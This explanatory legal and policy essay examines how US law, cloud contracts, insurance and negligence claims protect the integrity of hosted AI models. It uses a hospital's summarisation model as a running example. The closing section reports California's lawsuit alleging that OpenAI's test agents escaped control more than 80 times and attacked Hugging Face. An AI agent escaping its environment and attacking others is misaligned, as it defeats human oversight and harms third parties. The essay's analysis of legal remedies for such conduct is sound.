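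### What American law requires now

Several federal laws apply to American cloud providers when they handle certain kinds of data or serve certain customers. Ramzanali calls the market "unregulated", which is nearly true of its structure and of AI integrity in particular.

The health privacy law HIPAA matters most in the hospital case. A cloud company that stores patients' records for an American hospital or its supplier has duties under it even if the records are encrypted and the company doesn't have the key. The company must protect the records from unauthorised changes and report security incidents, including attempted break-ins, to its customer. If someone has improperly accessed or disclosed unencrypted records, the company has at most 60 days to tell the customer. Penalties can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

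HIPAA could therefore require the cloud company to warn the hospital company about the sign-in if the affected machines hold patients' notes. If they hold only the model's weights, HIPAA probably doesn't apply, because it protects patients' records rather than the software that processes them. An altered model could still damage every note it summarises.

Under a similar rule from American bank regulators, companies that provide certain services to banks must notify each affected bank as soon as possible about a security incident that has seriously disrupted, or is likely to seriously disrupt, a service for four hours or more. Regulators can also examine these companies, though no American law singles out the major cloud providers as DORA and the British system do.

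A 2022 law on critical infrastructure will require reports of major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to issue that rule. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but an incident affecting one hospital supplier's model would be too small to matter to Amazon's investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which would include selling one model and running another, but it usually can't impose a fine for a first offence. Congress hasn't passed a law on screening AI customers.

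The states mostly regulate developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. These developers must also tell the state within 15 days if someone steals or alters a model's weights and this leads to death or injury, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

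California's act comes close to protecting integrity itself, but it covers only models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and it doesn't bind a company that merely hosts them. The hospital company's model is far too small to be covered. State data-breach laws do bind hosts, but they concern personal information. California's requires a host to tell the owner of the data immediately if an intruder has probably acquired such information, but not if the intruder overwrites a model and takes nothing.

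The table compares the main laws by what they protect.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Maximum penalty | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developers, and their suppliers through a written agreement | Secure the system, keep logs; suppliers assist | 3% of turnover or €15 million for developers; no specific fine for suppliers | Integrity, indirectly |
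| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers | Secure the model and its infrastructure, report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Integrity |
| NIS2 | Medium and large cloud companies and data centres in the EU | Manage security risks, report within 24 and 72 hours | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for large companies | Continuity, and integrity of data |
| DORA | EU financial firms and 19 designated suppliers | Accept oversight and inspections | 1% of average daily turnover, each day for up to six months | Continuity |
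| UK critical third parties regime | Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle | Test resilience, report major incidents | Public criticism, or limits on services to financial firms | Continuity |
| EU Data Act | Cloud companies of every size | Help customers switch | Set by each country | Competition |
| Digital Markets Act | AWS and Azure | Allow data to move, don't exploit hosted data | 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | Competition |
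| HIPAA (US) | Hosts of patients' records | Protect the records, report incidents to the customer | About $2 million a year per requirement | Privacy, and integrity of records |
| US bank service provider rule | Companies that provide certain services to banks | Notify affected banks of serious disruptions | Enforcement orders and fines by bank regulators | Continuity |
| California's frontier AI act | Developers of the largest models | Publish safety practices, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Integrity, for the largest models |

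## Could contracts and liability enforce these duties?

A provider can promise more than the law requires, so the hospital company could try to negotiate a contract that protects its model. It could also sue if the provider's carelessness let somebody alter the model. The patients have no contract with the provider, so they could only sue.

### What the standard terms promise

Small customers usually accept a provider's standard terms by ticking a box. In its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS promises reasonable measures to help protect customers' content against "accidental or unlawful loss, access or disclosure". This promise omits alteration, which EU data protection law includes in its definition of a security breach. AWS also disclaims any warranty that content will be secure or "not otherwise lost or altered". If an intruder overwrote the weights, the hospital company could argue that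 the original file was lost, but it would have a stronger case if AWS had promised to protect files against alteration.

AWS does promise not to access or use customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. An employee who altered the weights for any other reason would put AWS in breach. But several other clauses limit what the hospital company could recover:

- AWS doesn't pay for the value of the customer's content, lost profits or indirect losses.
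- Its total liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the problem.
- If a patient sues AWS over the customer's use of the service, the customer must cover AWS's losses. The cap doesn't apply to this payment.
- Nobody outside the contract can enforce it, apart from AWS's affiliates and others the customer must protect from lawsuits.
- AWS's answers to a customer's security questionnaire don't become part of the contract.
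- Most American customers must take disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time.

AWS can also give formal notices by email, which count as received when AWS sends them, even if an intruder deletes them before the customer reads them. Microsoft and Google have long had similar 12-month caps in their standard cloud agreements.

The terms are even less helpful to a customer who suspects a model swap. AWS's managed model service, Bedrock, offers models from other developers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the clause that classes these models as "Third-Party Content", for which AWS gives no warranty. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the developer AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models. A customer could therefore buy a model from a developer that doesn't run it, while AWS, which does run it, gives no warranty that it is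 running the right model.

The service terms that AWS (2026) publishes alongside the agreement do give customers a credit for time when a service was unavailable. The credit doesn't cover a model swap, because a service running the wrong model is still available. The rules on acceptable use mostly bind the customer. For example, AWS (2025) forbids customers to use its AI services for intentional deception. The service terms also require customers to provide information so that AWS can check their compliance, but that clause gives customers no similar right to check AWS.

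Two of the service terms are more useful to customers. AWS lets them test its services and publish the results, as long as they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. This permits the audits that catch substituted models, although the disclosure could help a dishonest provider recognise the test next time. AWS also promises not to use a customer's content or usage data to compete with that customer's products. This is a structural duty set by contract, and it covers customers outside Europe, whom the Digital Markets Act does not protect.

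### Clauses that would create a duty

A better contract could include six clauses:

1. The provider will answer every request with the model version named in the order, at the stated numerical precision and with the listed safeguards on. It will give 30 days' notice of any change.
2. On request, the provider will supply a statement signed by the hardware, showing which software and weights are running.
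3. An examiner whom the provider didn't choose may test the service without warning and inspect its logs. The provider pays for the examination if it finds a breach.
4. If the provider has credible evidence that somebody has altered the weights, safeguards or logs, it will phone the customer's named contact within 24 hours, whoever is at fault.
5. The provider will require its resellers to accept the same terms and pass them on to their own customers.
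6. Anyone physically injured because the provider broke these terms may claim compensation from it directly, and the customer doesn't have to reimburse the provider.

The clause on the named model needs an exception for urgent security fixes, with notice afterwards. The attestation clause would sometimes require newer chips, which the customer might have to pay for. The reseller clause wouldn't stop the anonymous shops that sell fake GPT-5.

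Providers will most strongly resist the clause on injured outsiders. A cloud company that earns a few thousand dollars from a customer can't easily estimate how many patients that customer's product might hurt. The clause is easier to accept if it covers only the provider's own breaches and has a fixed annual limit, such as $10 million, that an insurer can price. English law has let contracts give outsiders enforceable rights since 1999, and American courts generally enforce such rights if the contract makes clear that the parties intended them.

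AWS already gives one warranty about the quality of its work. If its consultants don't work in a professional manner, AWS will redo the work or refund the fee, as long as the customer complains within 90 days. That deadline is reasonable for a badly written report, but a customer might take years to discover a model swap.

### How a cap can make a warranty worthless

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital company pays $60,000 a year for a managed service whose provider has promised to run the named model. The provider secretly uses a cheaper one, which saves it $9,000 a year and costs the hospital company $200,000 in corrections and complaints. The hospital company has a 10% chance of proving what happened.

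| Limit on damages | Most the provider could pay | Expected payment | Does the swap pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| One year's fees | $60,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Two years' fees | $120,000 | $12,000 | No |

The provider makes the same promise in each row, but the one-year cap makes breaking the promise cheaper than keeping it. Any limit above $90,000 would remove the profit in this example, so the hospital company wouldn't need unlimited liability. The company could also ask for a fixed payment for each proven swap, so it wouldn't have to prove its losses. Courts generally enforce such payments if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm rather than a punishment.

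The cap can be far lower when the fault is in a cheap service. Storing a 16-gigabyte model costs about $4.40 a year, assuming a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. If a fault in the storage service let an intruder overwrite the file, AWS could argue that its liability is capped at $4.40. The hospital company would reply that other services were involved, such as the one that checks passwords.

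Customers in the EU have better terms, because AWS doesn't apply its liability caps there to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a secret swap is surely wilful. American courts often refuse to let companies cap their liability for fraud, but an American customer would probably have to prove the fraud in private arbitration, so other customers might never hear about the case.

### Who could demand better terms

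Governments are the buyers best placed to demand such clauses, because they spend a lot and can set the same terms for every supplier. The American FedRAMP programme already requires cloud services to meet security standards before federal agencies use them. A national health service that asked for attestation could also demand prompt warnings, and every company selling it an AI tool would then have to get the same terms from its own provider. Governments can also abuse this power, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

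Legislators can go further and put terms into every customer's contract. AWS automatically adds special terms for customers covered by the EU's data protection law or its Data Act, so even a customer with one small account gets them without negotiating. This is a strong reason to make a few integrity clauses compulsory, since the hospital company can't negotiate them itself.

Large developers do have that power, but they mostly use it to protect their own weights. They could also help their users by licensing a model's name only to hosts that pass regular tests and disclose any change in precision. This would work best for commercial models, since many open-weight licences already let anyone run the model freely.

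Insurers have an interest in better clauses. An insurer that pays for the hospital company's loss can usually take over the company's claim against the provider, but the provider's liability cap still applies. The insurer could therefore offer lower premiums to customers with signed model files and contracts that set a higher cap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation of safety work can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get.

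AI insurers may take a long time to reach that point, because they have few past losses on which to base premiums. They can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes tampered models has no reason to care whether the hospital company checks signatures.

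Lenders could make security a condition of a loan, since a serious breach might leave a provider unable to repay it. But lenders mainly want repayment, which can conflict with customers' interests when a provider runs short of money.

### When the provider runs out of money

A hospital's AI supplier may rent machines from a company that leases its data centre from another company, which borrowed money to build it. If any company in this chain defaults, lenders can influence whether the service continues, as the researcher Claudia Koon Ghee Wee points out in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Internet Policy Review. The hospital has no contract with these lenders and may not know who they are.

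One example is a large data-centre campus in Louisiana that Meta developed with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. A separate company borrowed $27.3 billion, due in 2049, and Meta agreed to lease the buildings. If the leases end and the property has lost too much value, Meta may have to pay up to a fixed limit. These terms cover how investors get their money back, but not whether a service that depends on the buildings could continue or move elsewhere.

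Two provider failures show how much continued service depends on emergency funding. UKCloud, a British provider used by public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023 the customers had moved and the services had closed, reportedly without unexpected disruption. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered bankruptcy protection in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to keep it running, and the company said its services continued without interruption.

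Internet Policy Review uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the difference between the cost of running, moving or safely closing a service and the money that people can lawfully use in time. Suppose it takes 60 days to move the hospital assistant and other customers' systems, and the failing provider needs $20,000 a day to stay open, or $1.2 million in total. If its lenders will let it spend only $300,000, the gap is $900,000, and a contract that promises 60 days' help with moving doesn't provide that money.

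A new provider taking over an AI service may also need encryption keys, licences, trained staff and spare chips as well as a copy of the data, and hospitals may have to test the model again before they trust it. Integrity can suffer even while the service stays up, because a company that is short of money may stop replacing security staff or switch to cheaper models.

Customers could protect themselves by keeping a signed copy of the model and its settings elsewhere, and by paying into a reserve that can be spent only on an orderly closure. They could also copy an arrangement from commercial property, where tenants often get the landlord's lender to promise not to evict them if the landlord defaults, as long as they keep paying rent. A data centre's lender could similarly promise to keep machines on for 60 days after a default. A hospital supplier couldn't negotiate this, but a national health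 service or a large developer probably could.

### Suing for negligence

If the contract gives an injured patient no rights, the patient can still sue for negligence. Suppose a cloud company knows for two months about a flaw in the barriers between customers and doesn't fix it. An intruder uses the flaw to alter the hospital's AI assistant, the assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes, and a doctor prescribes that drug. In an American court, the patient would have to prove four things.

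The patient would first have to show that the cloud company owed them a duty of care. Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI* that courts consider the relationship between the parties, how much control the defendant had, and the context. The cloud company had complete control over the barriers but no relationship with the patient. It would also argue that companies don't usually have to protect strangers from criminals. The patient's best reply is an old rule that people who take on the job of protecting others and do it carelessly can be liable to outsiders, if the carelessness increases the danger or somebody relied on the protection.

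The patient must then show a breach, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care. A court can find a breach even if other clouds are equally slow to fix flaws. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, a company would find it hard to defend waiting two months to fix a known and serious flaw if the repair took an afternoon.

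Causation is probably the hardest part. The company will blame the intruder, the hospital supplier and the doctor who didn't check the notes. Och expects courts to disagree about whether later misuse breaks the chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Kierans and colleagues would borrow a rule from nuclear power, under which a plant's operator remains liable for harm that others cause if its security was inadequate. This makes sense for a cloud company too, since its barriers are meant to stop intruders.

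The patient must also show that the alteration probably caused this particular mistake. Suppose the original model left out 1% of allergies and the altered one leaves out 3%. Two of every three omissions are then due to the alteration, so there is a 67% chance that it caused any given patient's omission. Courts usually require more than 50%. But if a cheaper model leaves out 1.5%, only one omission in three is due to the change. In 10,000 notes about allergies, the cheaper model would cause 50 extra omissions, yet none of the 150 patients with omissions could prove a case from these numbers alone.

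Negligence law therefore works better against crude sabotage than against a slight, secret drop in quality. Good records can help. If somebody has kept both versions of the model, an expert can run the patient's notes through each and see which one leaves out the allergy. If the company destroyed its logs when it should have expected a lawsuit, a court may let the jury assume that the logs would have hurt the company's case.

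Finally, the patient must have suffered a loss. An allergic reaction counts, but if the doctor notices the mistake in time, there is usually no claim, however careless the cloud company was. The hospital company's losses are mostly financial, and many American courts don't let one business use negligence law to recover such losses from another when a contract covers the matter. There, the hospital company could recover only under the contract, up to its cap.

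The EU is making it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised product liability directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult. The directive mainly makes the hospital company liable, as the assistant's manufacturer. The provider of a managed model service might also be liable if the service counts as a component of the product, and a contract couldn't limit its liability to the patient. A company that only rents out machines is less likely to be liable.

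### Do companies' own policies count against them?

Congress hasn't set a general standard of care for AI, so courts may look at what a company said it would do. Och, a lawyer who represents companies in such disputes, warns that plaintiffs can use a company's internal policies and public statements as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, can have legal force in the same way.

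But courts don't automatically treat a company's own rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle used the store's safety manual as evidence and won at trial. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors they could treat the manual as evidence of what the company thought ordinary care required. The legal test is what a reasonable company would do, and the court didn't want to punish companies for setting themselves a higher standard.

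The worry about punishing high standards is serious, because a company that expects every promise to appear in a lawsuit will make vaguer promises. Och advises companies to publish policies they can carry out. Laws requiring specific commitments, as California's act does for the largest developers, would also help, since careful companies would then be at no disadvantage.

Cloud companies' best-known AI safety policies contain little about customers' models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, covers "first party frontier model development". For models that Microsoft rates as high-risk, it requires encrypted weights, restricted access, tests by simulated attackers, and protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk.

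The framework covers another company's model if Microsoft substantially retrains it, using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, but not if Microsoft only hosts it. Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, likewise concerns models that Amazon develops, so the hospital company gets no commitments from either framework.

A patient's lawyer could still use Microsoft's framework. Microsoft notes that it runs the infrastructure its own models train on, so it can protect them at every layer. If it protected its own weights from insiders but left a customer's weights exposed on similar machines, a court could take the framework as evidence that better protection was practical. Microsoft could answer that a small medical model doesn't need as much protection as a model that might help build weapons, and it would be right about the most expensive measures.

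### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Neither law requires the state to have a contract with OpenAI or to show that a particular person was injured.

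Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

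OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with the attorney general. The case was still at its first stage in December 2026, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

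The deception claim seems easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, while courts disagree about how far public nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. The California precedent helps Bonta, although escaped software is very different from lead paint.

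A win for California wouldn't make cloud companies liable for whatever their customers' agents do. OpenAI ran these agents itself and had turned off some of their safeguards, while a host usually does neither. The host in this case, Hugging Face, was the victim. The suit also doesn't test whether a host must compensate people who download a model that an intruder has altered.

The deception claim could matter more to hosts. A cloud company that advertises constant threat detection and then ignores its alerts could face a similar suit, even if its contract disclaims every warranty, because the state isn't a party to the contract. The same law could apply to a company that secretly swaps one model for another. Boone writes that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Civil penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would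 probably have to bring its own case to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems.
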